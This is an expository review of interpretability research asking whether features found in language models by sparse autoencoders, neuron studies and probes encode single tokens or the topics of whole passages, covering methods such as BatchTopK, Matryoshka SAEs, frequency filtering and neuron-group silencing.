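# Do features in language models encode single tokens or the topics of whole passages?

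## What it would mean for a feature to encode a passage

A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. It processes text as tokens, which are usually words or parts of words, and for each token it computes long lists of numbers that it uses to make its prediction. Interpretability research tries to explain these numbers in human terms. One popular method breaks them into features, each meant to represent one concept, and gives each feature a short label. Many of these labels describe a word, a suffix or a punctuation mark. But the model must also represent what kind of text it is processing, because it continues a contract as a contract and a recipe as a recipe. It is an open question whether that information has its own features or is spread across many features for words.

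In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) use the example "Photosynthesis is the process by which plants convert sunlight into energy." They argue that a feature for plant biology should be active throughout the sentence, while a feature for a capitalised first word should be active only on "Photosynthesis". The plant-biology feature would be passage-level because it represents a property of a stretch of text. The capitalised-word feature is token-level because its activity depends mainly on the current token and its immediate neighbours.

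### Why one token can carry a whole passage

Almost every current language model is a transformer, a stack of layers that repeatedly revise one vector per token. In each layer, attention brings in information from other tokens, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) reworks each token's vector separately. Grindrod (2026), in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*, describes the resulting vector as representing a word "as used at a particular point in a wider text". A token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that interpretability researchers often use, a hidden state has 2,304 numbers.

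Attention in these models runs only backwards, so the hidden state at position *t* depends only on tokens 1 to *t* (*Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, 2026). If each word in the photosynthesis sentence is one token (a real model might split "Photosynthesis" into several), the hidden state at "into" is a function of the first ten words. A feature read there can therefore stand for plant biology, although "into" has nothing to do with plants. At "Photosynthesis", if the sentence opens the text, any plant-biology signal has to come from the word itself. Words with little topical meaning of their own, such as "into" and "by", are therefore better places to look for passage-level features. Even the capitalised-word feature needs a little context, since the model has to distinguish the start of a sentence from a name in the middle of one.

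In principle, the hidden state at one token preserves the entire text before it. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that two different prompts almost surely give different hidden states at the last token. The squared distance between the two hidden states is a real-analytic (roughly, very smooth) function of the model's parameters, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of measure zero. One parameter setting that separates the prompts is enough to rule out the first case. When the prompts differ early on, the researchers construct such a setting by making an attention head attend to the first token that differs. Random initialisation therefore avoids the measure-zero set with probability one, and gradient descent does not lead into it. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the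 same last-token hidden state.

The theorem guarantees that two different prefixes produce different hidden states, but it does not guarantee that a later layer or a simple classifier can read a topic from the difference. The algorithm Nikolaou and colleagues use to recover the input text also relies on the hidden states at every position, and they leave efficient recovery from the last position's hidden state alone to future work.

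### From neurons to features

A neuron is one coordinate of a layer's activity. Labeling neurons one at a time is a poor way to find out what a model represents, because a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a study from the AI company Anthropic, describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that browsers send to web servers) and Korean text. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction, a particular mixture of many neurons. These directions overlap, but the overlap causes little interference as long as few concepts are present at once.

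Bricken and colleagues treat each feature as a direction. They approximate a layer's activity as a constant plus a sum of these directions, each multiplied by how active its feature is. They take no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. From a layer of 512 neurons they obtained more than 4,000 features, and Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* lists legal language, DNA sequences and nutrition statements among them. Those sound broader than single words, but a feature labeled "legal language" could still fire only on a handful of legal terms.

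The standard tool for finding such directions is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild hidden states, or other activity inside the model, from a few active features out of a large dictionary. Given a hidden state $x$ with $n$ numbers, the encoder computes $m$ feature activities, where $m$ is usually much larger than $n$, and the decoder turns them back into an approximation of $x$:

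$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values, and in some versions small positive ones, to zero. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises a loss that Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024), in *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, write in the general form

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,S(f(x)) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

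The first term is the reconstruction error. $S$ penalises feature activity, and $\lambda$ sets how strong the penalty is. In the early versions, $S$ is the sum of all feature activities. Some versions also need the auxiliary term, which brings back into use features that have stopped firing.

Ideally, an SAE would reconstruct the hidden state at "Photosynthesis" from the plant-biology direction, the capitalised-word direction and a few others, and the hidden state at "into" from the plant-biology direction plus something for prepositions. But the loss doesn't favour this outcome, because it is calculated separately for each token. If reconstruction and sparsity are the same, a plant-biology feature that fires on eleven tokens lowers the loss no more than eleven unrelated features that fire on one token each.

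### BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs

A penalty makes it hard to choose the number of active features in advance. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep exactly the *k* most active features for every token, even when there is little to represent. BatchTopK instead keeps the *B* × *k* largest activities across a batch of *B* hidden states and sets the rest to zero. The average stays at *k* per token, but in the test by Bussmann, Leask and Nanda some tokens had a single active feature and others more than 80. After training, a fixed threshold replaces this selection, so that a feature's activity at one token does not depend on which other tokens are processed with it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses BatchTopK for every SAE it trains. BatchTopK also carries over the assumption that the features of different tokens are independent, which *Priors in Time* (2025) derives from the method's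 objective.

Under a budget of this kind, a plant-biology feature that stays active throughout the example sentence takes up eleven places, while the capitalised-word feature takes up only one. If the plant-biology feature's activity at "the" falls just under the threshold, the SAE sets it to zero there, even though the hidden state may still point partly in that feature's direction. Bussmann, Leask and Nanda also cut their training text into sequences of at most 128 tokens, so no hidden state used to train their SAEs could reflect more than about a paragraph.

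Another difficulty with large dictionaries is that the pressure for sparsity breaks general features into specific ones, as Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) describe in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*. A feature for punctuation marks may split into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, or a specific feature may absorb part of a general one. In an SAE with 300 features, trained on a model of children's stories, they found a feature for female words and names. In one with 1,000 features, the corresponding feature no longer fired on "Lily", because a separate Lily feature had taken over that case. A plant-biology feature could similarly fail to fire on "plants" or "sunlight", where one would expect it to be strongest.

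Their remedy is to nest dictionaries inside one another like Russian dolls. They choose sizes $m_1 < m_2 < \dots < m_n$ and require the first $m_1$ features to rebuild the hidden state without help, then the first $m_2$, and so on. The loss adds up the errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \sum_{m \in \{m_1,\dots,m_n\}} \lVert x - (W^{\text{dec}}_{0:m}\,f_{0:m}(x) + b_{\text{dec}}) \rVert_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}}$$

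The earliest features in a Matryoshka SAE appear in every term of the training loss, so they have to be widely useful, while later ones can specialise. Nesting the features this way reduced reconstruction quality only slightly in the comparison by Bhalla and colleagues on Gemma 2 2B, where a Matryoshka SAE captured 75 per cent of the variance in the hidden states and a plain BatchTopK SAE captured 76 per cent. But *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that nesting does not guarantee the same useful features from one training run to the next. A general feature also does not necessarily encode a passage. A feature for punctuation marks is more general than one for commas, but it still turns on and off with single tokens.

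Grindrod raises a more basic objection to reading meaning into any of these dictionaries. If you printed each English word on its own sheet of paper and cut every sheet into ten columns, you could rebuild many words from shared columns, but the columns would not be parts of the words' meanings. So good reconstruction alone is not evidence of meaning, and further tests are needed to provide it.

### Probes, steering and automated labels

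A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "biology", from a model's hidden states or feature activities. If the probe does well on new text, the label can be recovered from those states or activities, though the model may not use that information.

Steering adds a multiple of a feature's direction to the hidden states while the model generates text. The researcher then compares this text with what the model generates without steering.

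In automated labelling, a second language model reads excerpts on which a feature is active and writes a short description of the feature. The wording of the prompt can determine in advance whether that description is about a word or a passage. The automated interpretability score measures how well a model can use the description to predict where the feature is active.

Grindrod examines the word "growing" in the opening paragraph of *Moby-Dick*, using the one-layer model of Bricken and colleagues. Only four features contribute noticeably, and their human labels are forms of "grow", words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me", "myself" or "I", and verbs to do with the body. None concerns the sea or even narrative prose. Grindrod chose the word because so few features fire on it. A one-layer model is also about as simple as transformers get, so the example illustrates the puzzle but doesn't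 settle anything about larger models.

### Topic, genre, style and discourse relations

A passage's properties include its topic, genre and style. Topic is the subject matter. Genre, as defined in *Automatic Detection of Text Genre* by Kessler, Nunberg and Schütze, is a recognised class of texts with a common communicative purpose and some formal traits connected with that purpose. A request for "novels about the French Revolution" specifies both a genre and a topic. *Organize the Web* (2025) similarly gives web pages one label for topic and another for format, which covers style, intent and venue. Style is how a passage is worded. "Plants basically eat sunshine" has the same topic as the photosynthesis sentence but a different style.

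A passage's topic, style, genre and register (the variety of language that suits a situation) are hard to tell apart. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (2021) finds no agreement on what separates genre from register, or either of them from style. *Textual Stylistic Variation* (2022) holds that, except in special cases, nobody can cleanly divide style from topic, since texts about legal matters tend to use legal jargon. A feature that is active throughout contracts might therefore represent either law or legal jargon, and it takes unusual texts, such as a chatty message about a lease, to find out which.

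Liu, Aoyama and colleagues (2024), in *GDTB*, describe discourse relations as links between parts of a text, such as cause or concession. Unlike a topic, which belongs to one stretch of text, a relation holds between two, so *Evaluation Benchmarks and Learning Criteria for Discourse-Aware Sentence Representations* (2019) gives its classifier a pair of sentences when it tests for the relations of the Penn Discourse Treebank, a standard collection of annotated newspaper articles. The example could continue with "so shaded plants grow slowly" or with "but some plants live without it". Both continuations are about plant biology, but the relation is result in the first and contrast in the second.

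Miao and Kan (2025), in *Discursive Circuits*, tested this kind of switch in GPT-2 medium, an older and fairly small model. The model should continue "Bob is hungry so" with "he goes to the canteen", and "Bob is hungry but" with "the canteen is closed". They looked for the connections inside the model that this choice depends on by estimating the effect of copying activity from the run with one connective into the run with the other. About 200 connections restored roughly 90 per cent of the model's preference for the right continuation. They had first trained the model further on the task, where it reached only about 80 per cent accuracy, and their result concerns connections, not features.

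Their test also states the connective, which real texts often omit. Of the 53,628 annotations in the Penn Discourse Treebank, Liu and colleagues count 21,781 as implicit relations, where the reader has to infer a connective such as "because". A feature that fires on the word "because" would miss all of these. Even a feature that encoded the relation itself would not look like a topic feature, because there is no reason to expect it to stay active through both clauses, and averaging over the passage would lose the order that separates cause from result.

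### Four claims about a feature

Someone who says a feature encodes the topic of a passage may mean that it stays active throughout the passage, that the topic can be decoded from its activity at a single token, that its activity indicates the topic once pooled across the passage, or that changing the feature changes the content the model writes next. Each of these can be true while the others are false.

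To show that a feature stays active, one has to check its activity on every token, including "is", "the" and "by". The plant-biology feature should stay active through all eleven words, and its activity should drop when the text turns to tax law. The drop matters because a feature that is active on all text would also stay active through the eleven words. Bhalla and colleagues measure smoothness by the largest jump in each feature's activity between neighbouring tokens, relative to the change in the hidden state. They also splice unrelated texts together to see whether the active features change at the joins.

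Decoding a passage's topic at one token requires a probe. The probe should be tested on passages it has not seen and compared with a classifier that gets only the token itself. If "biology" can be read from the hidden state at "into", the information must have come from context. That is primarily evidence about the hidden state, because a probe that uses 16,000 features at once may succeed by combining many weak clues, none of which is a plant-biology feature. To support a claim about one feature, the probe has to work from that feature alone, which is why Bhalla and colleagues also train probes on 1, 5, 10 and 20 features.

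Pooling combines a feature's values across many tokens into one number, and the result depends on the method. Suppose, with invented figures, that the plant-biology feature has activity 2 on all eleven words, while the capitalised-word feature has activity 9 on the first and zero afterwards. The plant-biology feature has the higher average (2 against 0.8), but the capitalised-word feature has the higher maximum (9 against 2). Token-level features can also describe a passage very well after pooling. Three features that respond only to the words "photosynthesis", "plants" and "sunlight" identify the topic when their values are added together. The capitalised-word feature's average over a long text reflects the number of sentences per word, and sentence length is one of the 55 surface cues from which Kessler and colleagues predict genre. Those cues gave 77.0 per cent accuracy on average, against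 77.5 per cent for cues that require grammatical analysis. Pooled results therefore need to be compared with plain word counts before they can support any claim about passage-level features.

The claim about content is causal, so the natural way to test it is steering. Grindrod recounts the best-known case, in which researchers strengthened a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Anthropic's model Claude until the model would write about nothing else and identified itself as the bridge. Strengthening the plant-biology feature during a weather report should likewise turn the report towards plants, in varied words and readable sentences, whereas strengthening the capitalised-word feature should at most produce capitals or new sentences. Bhalla and colleagues grade the output for both the presence of the concept and coherence, and they find that strong steering with existing SAEs commonly makes the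 model repeat a token. Output such as "plants plants plants" shows a change in vocabulary and little else. Steering also usually raises the direction at every token, often well above its normal range, so successful steering doesn't show that the feature stays active when the model simply reads about plants.

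## Single neurons that follow a context

Well before anyone trained sparse autoencoders on language models, researchers found single neurons that follow a context. A single neuron is easy to study because researchers can record its value at every token and set it by hand. The earliest examples come from recurrent networks, the usual kind of language model before the transformer.

### Memory cells in recurrent networks

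A recurrent network processes text one step at a time and passes a vector of numbers from each step to the next. Whatever it retains of the earlier text has to fit into that vector. In the long short-term memory network (LSTM), part of the vector consists of memory cells, and each step updates their contents $c$ by the rule

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t$$

The vector $g_t$ holds new content, $f_t$ and $i_t$ are gates with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. A cell keeps its value while its $f$ gate stays at 1 and its $i$ gate at 0, so an LSTM can hold one number constant through a whole passage. A transformer has no such cell and has to use attention to bring in the context at each token.

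Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character of *War and Peace* and of the Linux kernel's source code, then examined individual cells. One cell tracked line length; its activation started high after each line break and decayed with every character. Others switched on inside quotation marks or comments, and one became more active as code became more deeply indented. During training, error signals travelled back through only 100 characters, but the quotation cell stayed on through a quotation of about 230. The researchers suspect that it developed on short quotations and generalised to longer ones.

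To test whether the networks used distant text when predicting, Karpathy and colleagues compared the LSTM with a model limited to the preceding 20 characters. They looked at how well each predicted the closing brace that ends a block of code. When the matching opening brace was at most 20 characters back, the LSTM did only slightly better. Its advantage grew as the distance increased to about 60 characters, then slowly shrank. The comparison didn't involve switching off any cell, so the result is about the network as a whole. Karpathy and colleagues present the cells as examples and don't say how many there were.

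The quotation cell stays active throughout a quotation, as a passage-level feature should. But quotation marks show where a quotation begins and ends, so a single character can switch the cell on or off, whereas topics have no such markers. A year later, *LSTMVis* (2016), which presents a tool for inspecting these networks, still described it as unclear whether they learn phrases, grammar or topics without being explicitly trained to.

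Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, found a unit that tracks whether a review is positive or negative. They trained an LSTM variant with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews, one byte (roughly one character) at a time. Then they ran labelled texts through it, recorded the units after the last byte, and fitted a classifier with a penalty that favours using few units. A threshold on the one unit that stood out sorted film reviews from the site IMDB into positive and negative with 92.30 per cent accuracy, compared with 92.88 per cent for all 4,096 units.

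Every review ended with an added space, so the last byte was always the same. The unit's value at that byte could therefore only reflect the earlier text. This is a good example of decoding a property of a passage from one unit at one position.

The unit may not summarise the whole review. Radford and colleagues describe it as a running estimate of local sentiment, and they suspect that their model concentrates on the last few sentences of a long document. A classifier that used only single words and phrases of up to three words did nearly as well on the same reviews, reaching 91.87 per cent. On a larger set of Yelp reviews, all 4,096 units gave 95.22 per cent, slightly below the 95.64 per cent of a linear classifier built on 500,000 common words and phrases. The sentiment unit could be keeping something like a running total of favourable and unfavourable words, which would still be information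 about a passage, but of a fairly simple kind.

The unit also affected what the model wrote. The model generated favourable reviews when Radford and colleagues fixed the unit's value at 1 and unfavourable ones when they fixed it at −1. The sentences were varied and mostly readable. Some of the negative reviews still contained praise, such as "Great little item." The researchers think this may be because the training data had more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

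One explanation they offer for the unit is that tracking sentiment is very useful for predicting product reviews. If so, topics are less likely to get units of their own, because almost every review is favourable or unfavourable to some degree, whereas a topic such as plant biology helps to predict only a small share of all text.

Hand-picked neurons don't show how common units with long timescales are. *Mapping the Timescale Organization of Neural Language Models* (Chien, Zhang and Honey, 2020) used methods from neuroscience to estimate the processing timescale of each unit in a word-level LSTM. Less than 15 per cent of the units had long timescales and functions that nobody had yet explored. The method also assigned long timescales to units that earlier research had linked to long-range syntax, such as the agreement between a subject and a distant verb. A unit with a long timescale may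 therefore track grammar rather than the passage's topic.

### From word endings to contexts in transformers

In a transformer, most research on single neurons concerns the MLP layers. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer (also called a feed-forward layer) as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{FF}(x) = \sum_i f(x \cdot k_i)\, v_i$$

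Here $x$ is the vector for one token. Neuron $i$ has a key $k_i$, which determines what activates it, and a value $v_i$, which it adds to the layer's output in proportion to its activity. The function $f$ sets negative numbers to zero. *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) still uses this description and notes that such a layer typically has four times as many neurons as the hidden state has numbers.

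Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. They picked 10 neurons at random from each layer and found the 25 sentence beginnings that activated each neuron most strongly. Graduate students in language processing looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25 and marked each pattern as shallow, such as a repeated word, or semantic, such as a repeated topic. They found at least one pattern for every neuron, and an average of 3.6 per neuron.

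Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where a neuron's top examples often ended in the same word. Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16. One neuron in the first layer responded to text ending in "substitutes", while one in the last responded to text about television programmes. One of the television examples ended at "the", so the topic must have come from earlier words. A neuron in layer 5 mixed the two kinds of pattern unevenly. Of its 25 examples, 21 ended in the word "press", and only four had to do with news or the press as an institution.

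The researchers checked the trend by deleting single tokens from the top 50 examples for each of 1,600 neurons. Deleting the last token generally changed a neuron's activity more than deleting the first, but less so in the upper layers. This supports the claim that upper-layer neurons depend less on the current word.

The experiment can't show that a neuron follows a passage, because Geva and colleagues had split the articles into sentences. Their semantic category is also broad enough to include a neuron for text that ends in a time range, such as opening hours, which is a meaningful pattern but not really a topic. Moreover, one neuron usually doesn't determine the layer's output. A typical input activated between 10 and 50 per cent of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, and in at least 68 per cent of cases the layer's top prediction for the next word differed from that of every neuron in it.

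In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) searched seven Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for neurons that respond to longer contexts. They trained sparse probes, which are classifiers that use at most $k$ neurons. Training a probe with $k = 1$ finds the single neuron that best predicts a label. The labels for contexts were the language of European Parliament proceedings, the programming language of source files, and the collection a text came from, such as US patents.

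For these contexts, the probe used each neuron's average activity over a sequence as input. Gurnee and colleagues point out that an average can't distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. So they then recorded the selected neurons' activity at every token, and found some that were active almost only in French text, patents or Go code. Most neurons for such contexts were in the middle layers.

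They then fixed one neuron at zero for all tokens and measured the change in the model's prediction loss. This raised the loss on French sequences by 8 per cent on average in the model with 70 million parameters, but by only 0.2 per cent in the model with 6.9 billion. The loss on text outside the neuron's own context barely changed. One possible reason for the smaller effect in the large model is that it spreads the same function over more neurons, since it has about 524,000 MLP neurons and the small model has about 12,000.

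The French neuron is weaker evidence of passage-level information than the Go neuron. Most French words are recognisable as French on their own, so a neuron that responded to each one separately would also stay active through a French text. Gurnee and colleagues report that the neuron does fire on French names in non-French text. Many programming languages use the word "return", but the Go neuron responds to it only when the surrounding code is in Go, so its response must depend on context.

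None of the ten groups of labels in this study covered topics in the ordinary sense. The researchers found the closest thing to a topic neuron by accident when they probed for types of athlete. Some neurons seemed to respond to the names of players of a given sport. Their average activity for each word in the vocabulary suggested that most responded to the sport in general, although the hockey neuron looked more like one for Canada. These averages don't show whether a basketball neuron stays active on "the" in an article about basketball.

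Gurnee and colleagues are also careful about calling any neuron dedicated to one thing. One neuron identified the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) above 0.95. In ordinary text, however, less than half of its activations were on titles, and the rest were on section headings. The test data had hardly any headings, so these false alarms barely affected the score.

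### Splitting a neuron's activity by frequency

Instead of asking which texts activate a neuron, one can ask how fast its activity changes. Tamkin, Jurafsky and Goodman (2020), in *Language Through a Prism*, treat a neuron's values along a text as a signal, much as an engineer treats a sound recording. They write the neuron's values $a_1, \dots, a_N$ on $N$ tokens as a sum of cosine waves, from slow to fast. The weight of wave $k$ is

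$$w_k = \sum_{t=1}^{N} a_t \cos\frac{(2t-1)\,k\,\pi}{2N}$$

This is the discrete cosine transform, which audio and image compression also use. For $k = 0$ the cosine is always 1, so $w_0$ is the sum of the values, or $N$ times their average. Setting some weights to zero and reversing the transform gives a filtered signal of the same length. A low-pass filter keeps the slow waves and a high-pass filter keeps the fast ones.

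Suppose, using invented numbers, that a neuron has the values 7, 1, 7, 1 on the words "plants convert sunlight into". These values are the sum of a constant 4, for plant biology, and a fast component of +3 on nouns and −3 on other words. The four weights are 16, 3.25, 0 and 7.84. Dividing the first by four gives the average, 4, and most of the alternation is in the last. On "firms deduct losses from", the same neuron has the values 3, −3, 3, −3. Its average is now 0, and the other three weights are unchanged.

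No threshold on the raw values separates the two topics, because "firms" (3) in the tax text lies between "into" (1) and "plants" (7) in the plant text. A low-pass filter that keeps only the average gives every word in the plant text the value 4 and every word in the tax text the value 0. The filter removes the difference between nouns and other words, which makes the topic easy to read.

Tamkin and colleagues applied such filters to the final hidden states of BERT, a transformer trained to predict words hidden from the middle of a text. Unlike the models discussed so far, BERT has attention that runs in both directions. They divided the waves into five bands, filtered each of the 768 numbers in the hidden state, and trained probes on one token's filtered vector. The probes predicted the token's part of speech, the dialogue act of the utterance (such as an apology or a hedge), or the topic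 of the document, which was a posting to one of 20 internet discussion groups.

| Band | Waves kept, of 512 | Tokens per cycle | Intended scale | Label it predicts best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0–1 | 1,024, plus the average | Document | Topic |
| Mid-low | 2–8 | 128–512 | Paragraph | |
| Mid | 9–33 | 31–114 | Sentence | Dialogue act |
| Mid-high | 34–129 | 8–30 | Clause | |
| High | 130–511 | 2–8 | Word | Part of speech |

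The cycle lengths here come from the formula, in which wave $k$ repeats every $2N/k$ tokens. Tamkin and colleagues give lengths about a quarter of these, such as 32 tokens for wave 8 instead of 128. The order of the bands is the same either way, but the band that works best for dialogue acts covers slower changes than the paper suggests.

The low band did much better on topic than the unfiltered hidden state, as in the invented example. Even the best band did worse than the unfiltered state on part of speech, probably because slower information sometimes helps, for example in a long list of nouns. BERT was not trained to make this separation, so to that extent the researchers found the slow topical information rather than creating it.

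This result may still come from the sum of many word-level signals. The low band keeps only two of 512 weights for each neuron, one for the average over the text and one for a gradual drift. A neuron that only detects words for plants and light might have the values 8, 0, 8, 0 on "plants convert sunlight into". Its average is also 4, so a filter that keeps only the average gives the same output as in the earlier example. The filtered value at "into" suggests plant biology, although the neuron's own value there was 0. The result therefore describes pooled activity and doesn't show that topic is present at each token. The filter also uses later tokens to compute the value at earlier ones, which a model with one-way attention could not do while processing the text.

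In a second experiment, Tamkin and colleagues built the separation into the model. Their prism layer divides the hidden state into five equal parts and allows each part to vary only within one band. They trained BERT further with this layer and, for comparison, trained an ordinary BERT for just as long. With the prism layer, probe accuracy rose from 32.21 to 51.01 per cent for topic and from 47.09 to 54.02 per cent for dialogue acts, while accuracy for part of speech fell slightly, from 95.86 to 94.41 per cent. The prism model was also better at predicting words in the middle of a gap of 100 masked tokens, where only distant context could help.

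So limiting the speed of neurons can make a model use distant context more. But the slow neurons in this model are slow because the layer forces them to be, so they are not evidence that an ordinary model has such neurons.

### One neuron, several labels

Findings about what a neuron represents depend on the texts used to study it. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at which sentences activated single neurons most strongly. Among questions from Quora, neuron 221 seemed to respond to those about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the sentences that activated it most were about historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described characters taking a document, business card or walkie-talkie out of a bag or pocket.

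They then tested how common this was, using about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Two annotators looked at the top ten sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons. Both found a pattern in 80 per cent of cases, compared with 14 per cent for random sets of sentences. But each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four collections. Random directions in the hidden state showed a pattern about as often as neurons did, in 82 per cent of cases.

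The researchers attribute this to the geometry of BERT's space, where each collection occupies its own region. A simple linear classifier could separate the collections with high accuracy. Within a region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences farthest along any direction form a cluster in which an annotator will see a pattern. In another region, the same direction leads to a different cluster. Annotator error may add to the effect.

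Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish between global concepts, which become steadily more common along a direction from any starting point, and dataset-level concepts, which do so only within one kind of text. As a rough test, they checked whether a word's frequency steadily rose or fell as a neuron's activity increased. This held for 23 to 30 per cent of word-neuron pairs within a single collection, but for only 7.4 per cent when the novels and the Wikipedia passages were combined. Some directions seem to have a stable meaning, but many fewer than one would infer from a single collection.

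This problem is especially serious for topic labels because collections of text differ so much in topic. Suppose a researcher studies a neuron only on science textbooks and finds that its top sentences are about plants. The label "plant biology" might be right. But it might only describe the textbook sentences that happen to lie furthest in the neuron's direction, and the same neuron's top sentences in court records might be about property disputes. To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to test the label on several kinds of text. Labeling some random directions in the same way also helps, because if their topics are equally convincing, the method has shown little about the neuron.

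The objection applies less directly to the neurons studied by Geva and colleagues and by Gurnee and colleagues. Bolukbasi and colleagues use "neuron" to mean one number in BERT's final summary vector for a sentence, and Gurnee and colleagues argue that there is no reason to expect features to line up with single numbers in a hidden state. There is some reason to expect this inside an MLP layer, because the layer applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. Gurnee and colleagues also looked at activity on all tokens inside and outside a context, while Bolukbasi and colleagues used only the examples that activated a neuron most strongly.

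MLP neurons can still mislead in the same way. Gurnee and colleagues examined a neuron in the smallest Pythia model that responded to many different, unrelated phrases. However, in a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its top 20 examples were on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", so anyone who relied on that list would have taken the neuron for a detector of one German word.

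### Groups of neurons as the unit

If single neurons have several meanings, a combination of neurons might have one. Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025), in *Constructing Interpretable Features from Compositional Neuron Groups*, look for neurons that tend to be active together. They record the activity of all neurons in an MLP layer on many tokens, arrange it in a matrix $A$ with one column per token, and approximate it as a product:

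$$A \approx ZY, \qquad Y \geq 0$$

Each column of $Z$ represents a group of neurons and how much each neuron contributes. The entries of $Y$ are how strongly each token uses each group. Keeping only the largest entries in every column of $Z$ keeps the groups small. An SAE also produces directions, but here each direction is made of specific neurons in the model, and $Y$ shows which tokens it came from.

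The researchers tried this on Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 2B and GPT-2 Small, with 100 to 400 groups per layer. A language model described each group, then wrote five sentences that fitted the description and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers took the highest similarity between the group and the neuron activity at any token. More than 75 per cent of the groups scored higher on the fitting sentences than on the neutral ones, which was comparable to published SAEs. In steering, the groups outperformed both the SAEs and a method that uses labelled examples.

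The detection test takes the highest value in a sentence, so a group can pass by responding to one word. One of the example groups represents the word "resonate". Another, for historical documentation, looks more like a topic, but its top examples contain phrases such as "historical narratives" and "stone carvings". The method offers a better unit than the single neuron, but it doesn't show that a group responds across a whole passage.

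The groups also overlap. Those for the days of the week share a core of neurons, and each day has some neurons of its own that raise or lower the probability of particular words. A reader can therefore tell the day from the whole group, but not from a single neuron in the shared core. When Shafran and colleagues applied the method again to its own results, groups for JavaScript and Python merged into one for programming.

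Nordfors (2026), in the November preprint *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models*, makes a similar claim about far larger sets of neurons. He distinguishes a text's topic from its archetype, a pattern of relations that recurs across fields, such as a tipping point. In Qwen3.8-27B, which has about 1.1 million MLP neurons, he finds that very few neurons serve only one archetype or topic. Most contribute to several archetypes, topics and languages, and in his account the set of neurons distinguishes them. One unusually specialised neuron responds mainly to tipping points, but also a little to ecology and thermodynamics, where tipping points are a common subject.

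He tests each set of neurons by silencing it and asking the model for a text's pattern of relations and subject area. To silence a set, he sets its 40,000 to 53,000 neurons, about 4 per cent of the total, to zero at every token of the text and the answer. For a text about the collapse of an ecosystem, the intact model gave a critical transition as the pattern and ecosystem resilience as the subject. With the tipping-point set silenced, it no longer named a tipping point but still gave an ecological subject. With the ecology set silenced, it still described the pattern as a "critical phenomenon" but gave biophysics as the subject. Silencing as many random neurons, or the set for another archetype, did not change the answers.

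The second control, the set of neurons for another archetype, is more informative because those neurons were also chosen for their large contributions. Random neurons may matter less than neurons chosen this way. On this evidence, the damage is at least partly specific.

With the tipping-point set silenced, the model described the ecosystem text as an example of the Dunning-Kruger effect and gave its subject as "Ecological Nonsense". Nordfors counts this as keeping the topic. But the text contains the words "ecosystem", "species" and "ecologists", so naming the field does not require much understanding of the passage.

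There is also less evidence on topics than on archetypes. Nordfors shows the effect of silencing an archetype in 14 texts, but of silencing a topic in only two. In the ecology case, the model's answer quoted the non-existent word "biodity", apparently a damaged form of "biodiversity". This may mean the ecology set contains many neurons for ecological vocabulary. If so, silencing the set would remove the topic word by word, and the experiment would be compatible with a model that has no separate signal for the passage's topic. Recording the set's activity at words such as "the" and "by" would help settle this.

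Nordfors acknowledges that he wrote the test texts, ran them all, and then selected the cases he shows. Silencing an archetype's set removed the archetype on most texts, but cases where the topic also survived were less common. He calls the paper a proof of existence and reports no success rates. He also does not disclose how he determined which neurons belong to which set.

All the results in the preprint come from Nordfors's own runs, so it contains no independent check. He has released the sets, the texts and the code, so others can repeat the silencing and try the same sets on new texts, but they cannot rebuild the sets without the undisclosed method. This matters because, according to an appendix, he mapped 18 of the 30 models in the study on the paper's own texts. A set derived from the texts it is tested on could work much less well on ordinary writing, and Nordfors lists trying texts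 not written for the test as one of the next steps.

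## Ordinary sparse autoencoders: word detectors singly, topics when added up

Ordinary SAEs learn from each token separately. Many of their individual features look like word detectors, but when added up over a document, the features describe its topic quite well.

### Contexts, and tokens in contexts

Bricken and colleagues found some features for whole contexts in their one-layer model. One was active on Arabic script and another on base64, a format for writing binary data as letters and digits. Other features were active on one token in one kind of context, such as "the" in mathematical prose.

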